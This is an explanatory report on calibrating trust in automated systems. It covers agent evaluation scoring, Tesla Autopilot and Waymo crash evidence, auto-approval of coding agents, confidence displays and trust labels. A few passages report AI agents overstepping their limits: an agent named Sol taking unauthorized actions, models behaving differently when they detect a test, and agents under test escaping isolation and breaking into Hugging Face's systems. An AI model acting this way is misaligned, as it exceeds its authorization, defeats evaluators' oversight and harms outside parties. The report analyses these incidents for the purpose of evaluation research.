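The limits of the permitted area must also be clear. In earlier exercises that OpenAI describes, the institute named the networks that agents could attack and several systems that they could not. It also gave the agents internet access without saying how they could use it, and it thinks this may have contributed to two actions by Sol that it had not authorized. Breaching an unclear boundary is still a problem, because real instructions are often unclear, but it calls for a different remedy than breaching an explicit ban.

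Hsu and colleagues propose that an institution write down an agent's boundary before anyone tests it. This written claim covers how much the agent does without approval, where it operates, which actions it may and may not take, and what controls contain it. Each part implies a test that the agent can fail. For example, approval logs showing that people accept everything by reflex would disprove a claim that a person approves every payment.

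Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, so a test with no failures is weaker evidence of how they will behave in real use than it would be for a machine that cannot tell tests from real use.

### One overall trust score

People want a single number because a buyer comparing twenty drones cannot study twenty sets of charts. Whoever makes the final choice has to weigh the attributes somehow, but averaging them fixes the weights without showing the buyer. In the invented scores below, 1 is perfect.

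| Attribute | Drone A | Drone B |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Robustness | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Predictability | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Transparency | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Staying within authorised scope | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Security | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Average with equal weights | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Average with security counted twice | 0.73 | 0.80 |

Drone A ranks first when the criteria are weighted equally, even though most attempts to take control of it succeed. Doubling the weight of security puts drone B first. Both rankings use the same test results and differ only in the weight given to security, which is a matter of opinion. Doubling it might be right for a busy bridge but wrong for a disused one, and measurements of the drones can't determine which weight to use.

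Weighting metrics equally is also a judgement about their importance. Rabanser and colleagues give consistency, predictability and robustness equal weight by default, but they advise users to look at the separate metrics and to choose other weights if those suit the application better. They leave safety out of the average because an agent that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1 per cent would otherwise get an excellent score.

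A better case for a single number is based on harm. If engineers could express every kind of failure as an expected loss in the same unit, they could legitimately add the losses, and good scores elsewhere would not mask a large enough loss. Rabanser and colleagues do something similar for safety, multiplying how often an agent breaks a rule by how serious the breaches are.

The value judgement then lies in how breaches are weighted by severity. A minor breach counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a severe one as 1. An agent with minor breaches in 4 per cent of its runs therefore gets the same safety score, 0.99, as an agent with severe breaches in 1 per cent. Few customers would accept that four minor breaches are as bad as one exposure of their private data. A language model also classifies which breaches are severe, so its errors affect the score too.

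Even a perfect safety score would leave considerable uncertainty about how often an agent breaks rules. The airline test has 26 tasks with five runs each. If the runs were independent, an agent that broke no rule in any of the 130 could still have a true violation rate of up to 2.3 per cent. But runs of the same task are not independent, and if the outcome depended entirely on the task, the bound would be about 11 per cent.

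Minimum levels avoid much of this trouble. Hsu and colleagues propose no overall score, and a system that falls below the safety minimum is not approved even if its average performance is high. Máté and colleagues also grade each property separately, so a vacuum cleaner might reach level 4 for covering the floor and level 1 for protecting camera data. Chance and colleagues compare each quality with its own minimum but also propose a star rating for the public. The stars depend largely on how many independent methods support the assessment, so two systems with the same stars could have quite different failure rates.

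Setting each floor is also a value judgement, and some floors conflict. Chance and colleagues describe a self-driving car in a crowded market square, which is safest when it stands still but is then useless. However, a disagreement about a floor is confined to that attribute. If an engineer thinks 0.2 is too low for security, the manufacturer cannot justify it with the drone's excellent record in the rain.

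## Evidence from systems in use

Records of ordinary use cover conditions that test designers did not think of and people who have had months to get used to a machine that seldom fails.

Cars provide some of the most detailed records. The standards body SAE International classifies driving automation by level. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed but the driver must supervise it constantly, so a crash can reveal as much about the driver's trust as about the car. At Level 4, the automation does all the driving within set conditions and needs no supervisor, so a crash is mainly evidence about the car.

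### Drivers who stopped supervising Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system that combines cruise control with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. In April 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, closed a long investigation of it. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), investigators reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. They set aside 489, mostly because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. They sorted the other 467 into three categories.

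| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the car hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 |
| The car lost grip, for example on a wet road, and left its lane or the road | 145 |
| The driver switched off Autosteer by accident and the car left its lane or the road | 111 |

The frontal crashes are the clearest evidence that drivers had stopped watching. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives timings for 109 of them. In 59, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before the impact, long enough for a car at 70 mph to travel about 156 metres. In 19 of those 59, the hazard was visible for ten seconds or more. In 82 per cent of the 135 incidents with data on drivers' reactions, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash.

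These percentages don't measure how often Autopilot users stop paying attention. A driver who sees a hazard and brakes in time doesn't crash, so crash records will contain mostly late reactions even if most drivers are careful. NHTSA also gives no comparable figures for crashes in cars driven without automation, and some of those drivers would have been looking at their phones too.

The evidence about Autopilot's design is more useful for explaining the crashes. The drivers had met Tesla's criteria for being engaged, so meeting them did not show that a driver was watching the road. NHTSA compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' Level 2 systems and found it an outlier, with weak checks on the driver and few restrictions on use. When a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched Autosteer off, whereas the other systems NHTSA tested paused and resumed by themselves.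 NHTSA thought this could discourage drivers from staying involved in the driving, and that the name "Autopilot" could lead them to expect too much of the system.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot concluded that there was a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do, which is very close to a definition of over-trust. However, in its published findings, the agency inferred drivers' expectations from their behaviour and the car's design. Drivers may look away out of boredom even if they know that Autopilot can miss a stationary fire engine.

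The accidental switch-offs seem to be a different problem, because a driver may know exactly what Autosteer can do but wrongly believe it is still on. In 43 of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA studied in detail, the driver overrode the steering less than five seconds before the crash, which left little time to notice that Autosteer was off. A clearer display could help this driver, but a general warning not to trust Autopilot probably would not.

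### Why more driving may not correct over-trust

Drivers do not always learn a system's limits by using it. Walker and colleagues describe a road study in which 15 people used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, for the first time. They drove the same route ten times over two months. Their trust, measured with the scale by Jian and colleagues, rose steeply after the first drive and was stable from the fifth. The drivers had read about the system's limits in the manual, but their understanding of it stopped including limits they never met on the road.

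Walker and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should measure experience by the variety of situations a driver has met rather than by time or distance. A driver who has covered 20,000 kilometres of motorway without trouble has strong evidence that the car can follow a lane, but almost none that it can handle a lorry turning across a rural highway, the situation in a fatal crash in Virginia that NHTSA reviewed. Her trust may match the car's record on motorways but be far too high at junctions.

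Experience can do even less to calibrate trust when failures are rare, because a driver whose car makes one dangerous mistake in several years may have no chance to learn to expect it before it happens.

### A remedy that is hard to evaluate

In December 2023 Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 US cars with Autopilot. The remedy was meant to make warnings more effective and reduce confusion about whether the system was on. According to text quoted by Teslarati, it also suspends drivers from Autosteer if they repeatedly fail to show that they are paying attention. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 cars as remedied, or 98.8 per cent. This figure measures installation, not whether drivers now watch the road.

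NHTSA opened a review of the remedy on the day it closed the investigation. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 post-remedy crashes in the same three categories and raises concerns from preliminary tests of remedied cars. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it, and Tesla had made related software changes outside the recall.

The crash counts before and after the recall do not show whether the remedy worked very well or hardly at all. In the year to August 2023, NHTSA placed 216 crashes in these categories, or about 18 a month. Twenty crashes in the four and a half months after the recall would be about 4.5 a month, a fall of 75 per cent. But the 20 were only the crashes NHTSA had identified when it opened the review, some cars got the update later than others, and nobody has published how far people drove with Autopilot on in either period.

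Tesla's own records are too incomplete to show how safe its cars are. NHTSA found that the company automatically receives data mostly on crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and only if the car has a mobile connection and its antenna survives. Airbags deploy in 18 per cent of crashes reported to police. If a manufacturer counted only airbag crashes for its own cars but every police-reported crash for other cars, a car with an average record would appear to crash 82 per cent less often. Comparing only airbag crashes for both groups would avoid this error, but would still miss crashes the company never learns about.

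### Crash rates of driverless cars

Waymo publishes how many miles its Level 4 robotaxis drive with nobody at the wheel, so researchers can calculate a crash rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) summarises a peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Single-vehicle crashes with a reported injury were also significantly less common.

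That study is Waymo's own. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, has since done a separate analysis, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint submitted to a journal. It compares about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with about 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same areas, excluding motorways.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Ratio (95% interval) |
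|---|---|---|---|---|
| All that a person would probably report to police | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| With a non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Hitting the vehicle in front | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Being hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

The overall reduction is 68 per cent, or 60 per cent at the less favourable end of the interval. The results for particular kinds of crash are much less certain. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists could be anywhere from well below the human rate to more than three times as high.

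Waymo had no fatal crashes in the study's 50 million miles, but fatal crashes are too rare for this record to show whether Waymo has fewer of them than human drivers. At the human rate, it would have had about 1.1 on average over that distance, with a one in three chance of none. A longer record is more informative. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo reported reaching 200 million miles in February 2026, a distance over which human drivers would have between four and five fatal crashes on average.

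### What the comparison assumes

Companies had to report almost any contact involving a driverless car to NHTSA, while human drivers don't report around half of their crashes to the police. To make the two sets of reports comparable, Teoh and colleagues read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. They ignored damage to expensive sensors, which a minor bump can cause. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on each judgment.

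The result depends heavily on which incidents are judged reportable. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 incidents in the sample. The researchers classed 25 as reportable, 39 as "maybe" and 308 as not reportable. Counting only the 25 would put Waymo's rate 88 per cent below the human rate, and counting all 372 would put it 83 per cent above. Teoh and colleagues included the "maybe" cases in their count, which raises Waymo's rate.

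Misjudgement still cannot easily explain the whole difference. Waymo would need about 203 reportable crashes to match the human rate, which would mean the researchers had wrongly dismissed 139 of the 308. Some evidence suggests they did not. Across all companies, the federal data record police involvement in 16 per cent of the incidents they dismissed, compared with 68 per cent of those they classed as reportable.

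The overall figure also combines cities with different results. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 per cent below it in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 per cent above the human rate, but Waymo had only two crashes there, and with one fewer its rate would have been 48 per cent below the human rate. Waymo does a larger share of its driving in San Francisco, where human crash rates are low, than people in the four areas do. However, weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's miles there changes the overall reduction only from 68 to 67 per cent.

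Other differences are harder to correct. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human crashes. Waymo may drive more on slower roads, but no mileage data by speed limit exist for either group. The human crash rate also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it is a fair benchmark for whether robotaxis are safer than the drivers now on the road, but a low one for how safely a car could be driven.

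The injury figure is lower partly because robotaxis often drive with nobody inside. About half of the Waymo cars in the reportable crashes were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. Jang estimates the size of this effect in a broader set of serious driverless crashes, which includes other companies. Someone was injured in 28 per cent of those crashes, compared with 66 per cent of similar crashes of human-driven cars. When the driverless car had someone inside, the figure was 44 per cent. Empty cars therefore account for about 42 per cent of the gap in how often a crash causes injury. Having fewer people in cars benefits public safety, but a passenger deciding whether to get in should not count that benefit.

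Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on interpreting crash descriptions. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than for the general driving population. Compared with recent cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent. These reductions may be larger than the IIHS figure partly because liability claims are usually made against the party at fault, and Waymo's cars are hit by others more often than they hit others. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports a still higher figure from the company, but for serious crashes rather than claims. Because the percentage varies with the outcome measured, a claim that robotaxis are "safer" by some percentage is hard to interpret unless it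 names the outcome.

On balance, the evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers in these cities is strong, because separate teams using different records found large reductions. This evidence does not apply to other companies' cars.

### Automatic approval of software agents

Coding agents, which write and run software for a user, raise the same question as Autopilot. Users can often choose to approve each action or let the agent proceed without asking. If people switch to automatic approval as they gain experience, they may have learned that the agent is reliable or grown tired of approving each action.

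Suppose a developer takes 30 seconds to review an action, loses two hours to each bad action she lets through, and catches half of the bad actions she reviews. A review then saves her an average of 3,600 seconds multiplied by the agent's error rate, so it is worth her time only if more than 1 in 120 actions is bad. Automatic approval is sensible if the true error rate is 1 in 1,000, but if it is 1 in 20, she saves 30 seconds and loses an average of three minutes with each review she skips.

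Her approval log would look identical in both cases because it doesn't record how often the actions she approved were wrong. Someone would have to check a random sample of them to find out which case applies. They would also need to separate the actions by type, since letting an agent rename a variable is very different from letting it delete a database. A developer who still approves deletions manually shows some functional specificity in her trust, which an overall approval rate would hide.

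Comparing new users with experienced ones can also mislead, because cautious users may be more likely to quit. Suppose 20 of 100 new users approve everything automatically, and 60 of the 80 more cautious users later stop using the agent. Half of the 40 who remain use automatic approval, although none of them has changed their behaviour. Researchers need to follow the same people over time to rule this out.

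Manual approval is also weak evidence of distrust. A user who clicks "approve" 200 times without reading looks more careful in the log than one who lets the agent work and then reads all the finished code.

### A trusted barrier that failed

Companies can test an agent they do not trust if they trust the barrier around it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had relied on the test being isolated from outside systems, but the isolation failed. OpenAI and METR both published reports on the incident.

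In computer security terms, the isolation was a trusted component, since other people's safety depended on it, but it was not trustworthy for this use. Asking the testers how much they trusted the agents would not have revealed the problem, because they could have been very suspicious of the agents and still trusted the isolation too much.

One such failure is not enough to estimate how often agents get out of a test, because that also requires a count of comparable tests in which the isolation held. After such a failure, though, a company should check every other test that depends on the same kind of barrier.

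### Limits of field records

Many field records count incidents but not how much the system was used, so they cannot give an incident rate. Teoh and colleagues found 41 probably reportable crashes by driverless cars from Cruise, another robotaxi company, compared with 64 for Waymo. These counts do not show which company's cars were safer, because US companies must report crashes but not miles, and Cruise's mileage was not available for the comparison. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that Waymo provides its driverless mileage voluntarily. A company with a bad record has less reason to disclose its mileage.

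Jang avoids the need for mileage data by studying which kinds of crash are most common. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. This comparison can help engineers decide where to look, but it cannot show that driverless cars are safer at turning, because the shares would stay the same if a company's cars had ten times as many crashes of every type.

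Companies also write the descriptions that researchers rely on. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. When Jang had a language model classify the same crashes from these descriptions, it classed the automated car as the striking vehicle in only 7, although it was instructed to ignore fault. The descriptions can also be incomplete. Of 112 crashes with an airbag deployment recorded in the structured data, the model classed 20 as too minor to report, and none of those 20 descriptions mentioned the airbag. Teoh and colleagues reduced this problem by counting every crash with a recorded airbag deployment as reportable.

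Towing can be a misleading sign of crash severity, even though it appears objective, because robotaxi companies tow not only badly damaged cars but also those that cannot resume driving themselves after a slight knock. In Jang's data, only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes, and the other vehicle was towed in 159. If any tow counts as a sign of severity, reversing crashes make up 10.3 times as large a share of serious driverless crashes as of serious human ones. If only tows of the other vehicle count, no reversing crashes count as serious.

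Changes in reporting rules can also affect crash counts. In June 2025, NHTSA raised the damage threshold for reporting driverless crashes, so a fall in reports after that date may not mean that the vehicles became safer. To follow a trend across the change, researchers must apply the same threshold to both periods.

The system can change during a study. Waymo's crash rate fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, which could reflect better software, different roads or luck. With 16 crashes in the first year and 47 in the second, the 95 per cent interval for the change runs from a fall of about 62 per cent to a rise of about 19 per cent. Combining the years gives a more precise rate, but it averages over software versions that are no longer in use. Studying each version separately leaves too few crashes to tell the versions apart.

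A software update does not always fix the fault it was written for. CBT News reports that NHTSA opened a review of 2,895 Waymo vehicles over violations involving school buses. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo completed its software remedy in November 2025.

Individual cases are often the first sign of such faults, and they can show investigators how a failure happened. But they can affect public trust far more than they should affect estimates of a crash rate. Teoh and colleagues note that two crashes, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian and a Cruise car dragged one, were enough to damage public confidence and shut down both companies' programmes. Those crashes justified close investigation of the two companies, but they provided almost no information about how often a Waymo car would crash.

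## Displays, ratings and labels that show users how far to trust a system

A bridge company may know how many cracks its drone misses in shade, but the figure helps a supervisor only if they see it and know what to do about it. Designers can show users how far to trust a system by displaying a signal with each output, rating the system as a whole, or publishing a label or report about it. Any of these can change how much people say they trust the system without changing what they do, or change what they do without improving their decisions. Experiments therefore need to measure reported trust, reliance and the accuracy of the final decision separately.

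### Confidence shown with each output

The simplest signal is a percentage beside each output. *Effects of reliability indicators on usage, acceptance and preference* describes other forms, such as an icon that fills like a gauge, a circle around a position on a map, and a bar beside a car's main instruments.

All of these depend on confidence calibration, the match between the probability a system states and how often it is right. Suppose the drone marks 100 labels "90% sure" and 70 of them are right. A supervisor who reads the display correctly will expect 90 to be right, so she over-trusts the drone by 20 percentage points. Teaching her about percentages would not help, because the error is in the drone's stated confidence.

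The error can be expensive. Suppose a wrong label costs the company £1,000 on average, and sending a climber, who always finds the right answer, costs £200 per joint. Sending a climber is worthwhile when the chance of a wrong label is above 20 per cent. The display shows a 10 per cent chance, so the supervisor accepts all 100 labels and expects the mistakes to cost £10,000. In fact 30 labels are wrong and cost £30,000, whereas sending climbers to every joint would have cost £20,000.

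Engineers can correct the display if they have records of which labels were right, for example by showing 70 per cent wherever the software produces 90. Users can also learn to correct for the error themselves, as participants did in *Learning to Trust*, but only if they find out when the system was wrong. A supervisor who accepts a label without checking may never find out.

A display needs more than good calibration to be useful. Suppose two drones each get 70 of 100 labels right, and both are perfectly calibrated. The first shows 70 per cent confidence on every joint, while the second shows 95 per cent on half the joints and 45 per cent on the rest. With the first drone, the supervisor does best to send climbers to all the joints, which costs £20,000. The second drone's display shows her where to check, so she can accept the 50 confident labels, whose mistakes cost £2,500 on average, and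 spend £10,000 on climbers for the others, for a total of £12,500.

A language model's confidence can be measured by a number the model writes when asked, or by the probability it assigned to its answer. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* compares the two on 2,487 medical questions. Every model tended to be overconfident, especially the smaller ones. The models' Brier scores, where lower is better, ranged from 0.10 to 0.42 for written confidence and from 0.09 to 0.35 for answer probabilities. GPT-4o scored best on both, but it is now an old model, so these figures don't show how large the problem is today.

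Better scores on such tests do not guarantee better decisions. *From Calibration to Collaboration* (Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) analyses 40 methods for estimating language models' uncertainty and argues that current practices are not well suited to producing estimates that help people with real tasks.

### A machine's assessment of its own competence

A system can report high confidence in an output even when it is not competent at the task. Software that must label every joint "cracked" or "sound" may give one label a high probability even when the photograph is unlike anything in its training data. A separate self-assessment can warn the user that the case is unfamiliar.

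Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, a study of explainable AI, used a skin-cancer classifier that gives each image two scores from 0 to 100. The melanoma score rises with the estimated likelihood of cancer. The reliability score depends on how closely the classifier's processing of the image resembles its processing of similar training images. One image had a melanoma score of 98 but a reliability score of only 11, meaning that the classifier strongly favoured melanoma but its training gave little support for the prediction.

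To find the chance that a prediction with a reliability score of 11 is right, someone would have to count how often predictions with similar scores were right. The score itself does not mean an 11 per cent chance. A prediction can also score well and be wrong because of errors in the training data. If the people who labelled the training photographs always mistook a certain stain for a crack, a new photograph of that stain could score well because it resembles those photographs, and the drone would still report a crack.

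A machine can also assess itself before it starts a task. The drone could simulate its planned flight 1,000 times and show the supervisor that 940 of the flights succeeded. But if the simulation leaves out gusts of wind, 94 per cent will overestimate the chance of success on a windy day. The drone may have planned its route with the same simulation, so the self-assessment would not show that the route was unsuitable for wind.

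*Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* notes that showing such information all the time can increase workload. Some systems therefore show it only at certain times, such as when software detects that a user trusts the system too much.

### The Trust Calibration Maturity Model

A buyer choosing among drones needs information about each one as a whole. In *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness*, Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues (2025) propose rating a system on five dimensions, each from level 1 to level 4. Each rating applies to one task, so a drone could have different levels for inspecting concrete joints and steel cables. A system reaches a level only if it meets all of that level's criteria.

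The criteria for performance show how the levels work.

| Level | Description | What it would mean for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not addressed | Nobody knows how many cracks it finds |
| 2 | Basic | Engineers have measured it on a similar task, such as finding cracks in roads |
| 3 | Systematic | They have measured it on bridge joints and estimated the uncertainty |
| 4 | Comprehensive | They have covered every relevant condition and measured how well supervisors inspect bridges with it |

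A high level here means that people know the system's performance well, even if it is poor. A drone that finds half of all cracks could reach level 4 if engineers had thoroughly established that rate, while one that finds 99 per cent would be at level 1 if nobody had tested it.

Steinmetz and colleagues rate two example systems. One is ChatGPT with GPT-4, used to answer nuclear science questions for an analyst who checks whether countries are complying with non-proliferation agreements. The other is a set of PhaseNet models, which detect the arrival of earthquake waves in sensor recordings from Italy.

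| Dimension | ChatGPT | PhaseNet |
|---|---|---|
| Performance characterisation | 2: results on general science questions only | 3: results on Italian data, with uncertainty |
| Bias and robustness quantification | 2: some studies, but none on nuclear questions | 1: no robustness measurements |
| Transparency | 1: users cannot inspect the model's internal weights | 2: experts can experiment with the model |
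| Safety and security | 2: safeguards exist, but users cannot verify them | 1: no safeguards |
| Usability | 3: an intuitive interface and useful documentation | 1: users need programming skills |

PhaseNet gets the higher level for performance because its users know roughly how often it fails. Its recall, the share of real wave arrivals it detects, is 0.80 ± 0.05, so it misses about one in five. ChatGPT did well on general science questions, but there are hardly any public sets of nuclear science questions to test it on, so the analyst would have to guess how well its general ability applies to nuclear science.

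The levels don't mean the same thing in every dimension. Level 3 for performance requires only that performance be measured well, whereas level 3 for safety and security requires the system to prevent attempts at misuse. Level 3 for usability requires an interface that has been tested and takes account of the test results. A buyer who sees "3" in all these rows could easily think the performance rating means that the drone performs well.

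Steinmetz and colleagues recommend that an expert familiar with the system do the scoring, and they acknowledge that some criteria are subjective. That expert will often be a developer, who has a reason to score generously. Samuel Myren, one of the model's authors, also led the research on the PhaseNet system in the example. PhaseNet's three scores of 1 don't suggest favouritism, but a buyer would still want an outsider to repeat the scoring.

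The levels are meant to accompany performance figures, and a buyer needs both. "Level 3, finds 80 per cent of cracks" is useful, but a buyer can't tell from "level 3" alone how many cracks the drone will miss. Steinmetz and colleagues say the model has been very useful in conversations about what a task requires, but they do not report an experiment on whether it helps users trust systems appropriately.

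### Labels and system cards

Labels and standard disclosures cover some of the same ground but differ in who prepares them and what they leave out.

| Disclosure | What it reports | Who checks it | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7001 | Transparency level from 0 to 5 for each group of people | The maker or an outside assessor | How well the system does its job |
| VDE SPEC 90012 | Grades from A to G for several values | The maker or an outside assessor | Whether the grades are good enough for a particular use |
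| System card | A developer's account of a model's abilities, risks and safeguards | The developer, sometimes with outside testers | How the model performs in the user's own setting |

IEEE 7001, the final version of P7001, sets separate transparency levels for users, the public, certifiers, accident investigators and legal experts. For users, level 1 requires clear documentation and level 2 adds interactive training. At level 3, a drone's supervisor can ask why it just skipped a joint, and at level 4 she can ask what it would do if the wind rose. Level 5 requires continuous explanations that adapt to the user's needs.

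A drone could meet these requirements and still be bad at finding cracks or give misleading explanations. Steinmetz and colleagues point out that the explanations language models give after answering often do not match how they produced the answer. To check whether explanations are accurate as well as available, an assessor would have to change the cause an explanation gives and see whether the system's behaviour changed too.

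VDE SPEC 90012, from the German technology association VDE, grades transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability from A to G, much like the energy label on a refrigerator. Assessors break each value down into criteria and then into things they can observe. An energy label is based on one physical measurement, the electricity the refrigerator uses in a standard test. There is no such measurement for accountability, and even a reliability grade may depend partly on the maker's procedures rather than on a failure rate. The specification sets no minimum grades, so a buyer has to decide whether a C for privacy is acceptable in a hospital or only in a warehouse.

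System cards are reports that AI developers publish with new models. They can contain much more detail than a label, including failed tests and known weaknesses. However, the developer usually decides which tests to run and how to describe the results. The results may also not apply when a company gives the model access to its own files and software.

Many products lack even basic disclosures. Ventura and colleagues cite a review of skin-care apps with AI features, which found that the apps had limited validation and gave inconsistent information about their supporting evidence and regulatory status. Users of such apps may have no test results to look up.

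### What displays change in people's beliefs

People who use a chatbot usually see its words but not its internal confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied how well the words convey that confidence. Participants read a multiple-choice question and a model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. Most lacked the expertise to answer the questions alone, so they had to rely largely on the explanation.

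In the study's first set of experiments, 122 people read ordinary explanations from three language models and tended to overestimate how often the answers were right. The models' internal confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than these people did. In the second set, another 179 people read explanations that the researchers had altered to express low, medium or high confidence at one of three lengths. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers even when the answers were no more accurate.

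When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people estimated more accurately how likely its answers were to be correct and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A designer could achieve this without showing numbers by having the model begin uncertain answers with suitably uncertain language.

The overestimation is harder to interpret than this improvement. The researchers chose questions to spread the models' confidence fairly evenly from low to high, so the set contained more difficult questions than the original collections, and the models got only 50 to 63 per cent right. Someone who knew how well a model usually does would therefore have overestimated it in this experiment. The choice of questions does not explain why longer text raised people's confidence.

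Ventura and colleagues tested whether telling people about a system's limits before they use it would improve their trust calibration. They recruited 418 people in the UK, and everyone received general information about the skin-cancer classifier. The introductions then differed among five groups:

- no example predictions
- examples of confident predictions
- examples of unconfident predictions
- one example of each
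- one of each, plus a warning that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change the prediction greatly

Each participant then saw 15 predictions and rated their trust in each one, its trustworthiness and its probable accuracy.

People who saw the warning trusted the predictions more than people who saw no examples, with average scores of 0.73 and 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other groups' scores did not differ significantly from either. The warning may have made people think better of the developer for admitting a weakness, or feel that they understood the classifier better. On a longer questionnaire about the whole system, the difference between the warning and no-examples groups disappeared once the researchers adjusted for participants' general readiness to trust and a few other characteristics.

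Whether the warning improved calibration depends on which benchmark the researchers compared trust with. The calibration of trust differed significantly between the two groups on three of the six benchmarks, and the calibration of estimated accuracy differed on four. One system can score differently on each benchmark. Suppose the drone inspects 80 cracked and 120 sound joints, finds 60 of the cracks and raises 10 false alarms. Its overall accuracy is 85 per cent, but it finds only 75 per cent of the cracks. A supervisor whose trust is 80 per cent under-trusts it by the first measure and over-trusts it by the second.

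Which set of 15 predictions a participant saw explained about 31 per cent of the variation in trust calibration, while the introductions added only about 3 per cent. Ventura and colleagues suggest that participants noticed differences in the quality of the predictions, but much of the 31 per cent could be a result of the calibration measure itself. If every participant rated every prediction 0.7, they would still count as over-trusting a set that was 60 per cent accurate and under-trusting one that was 80 per cent accurate. The trust ratings themselves are a better guide to what people noticed, and the prediction set explained only about 6 per cent of the variation in them.

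Participants' calibration did not improve over the 15 cases. This is unsurprising because they never saw the true diagnoses, so they could not learn which predictions were wrong. They made no decisions with the classifier, so the experiment cannot show whether the warning affected reliance.

### What displays change in reliance

Hedged wording can change whether people accept an answer. *I'm Not Sure, But… (2024)* reports a pre-registered experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, some with the help of an imaginary AI search engine. When the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the engine less often and were more accurate. Further analysis suggested that they accepted fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

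In El Ali's (2026) study of 68 people, participants trusted a model more and adopted its advice more often when its reasoning expressed certainty, and did both less when it expressed uncertainty. The study varied certainty separately from whether the reasoning was correct, so a company could increase reliance on its chatbot by making it sound certain, without improving its answers.

Experiments on hedging also differ in how researchers choose which answers to hedge. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration (2026)* compares two methods. One uses the researchers' knowledge of the right answers to add hedges to about half of the wrong responses. The other, which is the only one a real product could use, adds hedges when the model's uncertainty is high.

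Hedging only responses known to be wrong gives users much better information than a real system's hedges would. Suppose 20 of 100 responses are wrong. If researchers hedge 10 of those 20, every hedged response is wrong. A real system might hedge 10 wrong responses and 15 right ones, so a user who rejected all 25 would reject more right answers than wrong ones. An experiment with perfectly placed hedges can show how people respond to good information, but it overstates how much a real model's hedges would help them.

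Reported trust can also fall without a detectable change in reliance. *PaperTrail (2026)* presents an interface that helps people check the claims in a model's answers about research papers against the evidence for them. Twenty-six people used both this interface and a simpler one. They reported less trust in the language model with PaperTrail, by 0.44 standard deviations, but their reliance did not differ significantly. Several participants edited the model's answers very little because they were short of time. They may have become more suspicious without having time to act on it. The sample was also too small to rule out a modest change in reliance.

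### Whether decisions become more accurate

Better-calibrated trust may not produce better decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked people to predict, with help from an AI, whether others earned more than $50,000 a year. Showing the AI's confidence helped people adjust their trust to each prediction, but did not make their final answers more accurate. This may be because people knew little that the AI did not.

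The drone supervisor could have the same difficulty. Suppose she and the drone, judging from the same photographs, are each right on 55 per cent of the joints where the drone shows low confidence. Even if she responds perfectly to the display by ignoring the drone on those joints, she will still get 55 per cent right. The display would improve the inspection only if she had a better source of information, such as a second photograph or a climber's inspection.

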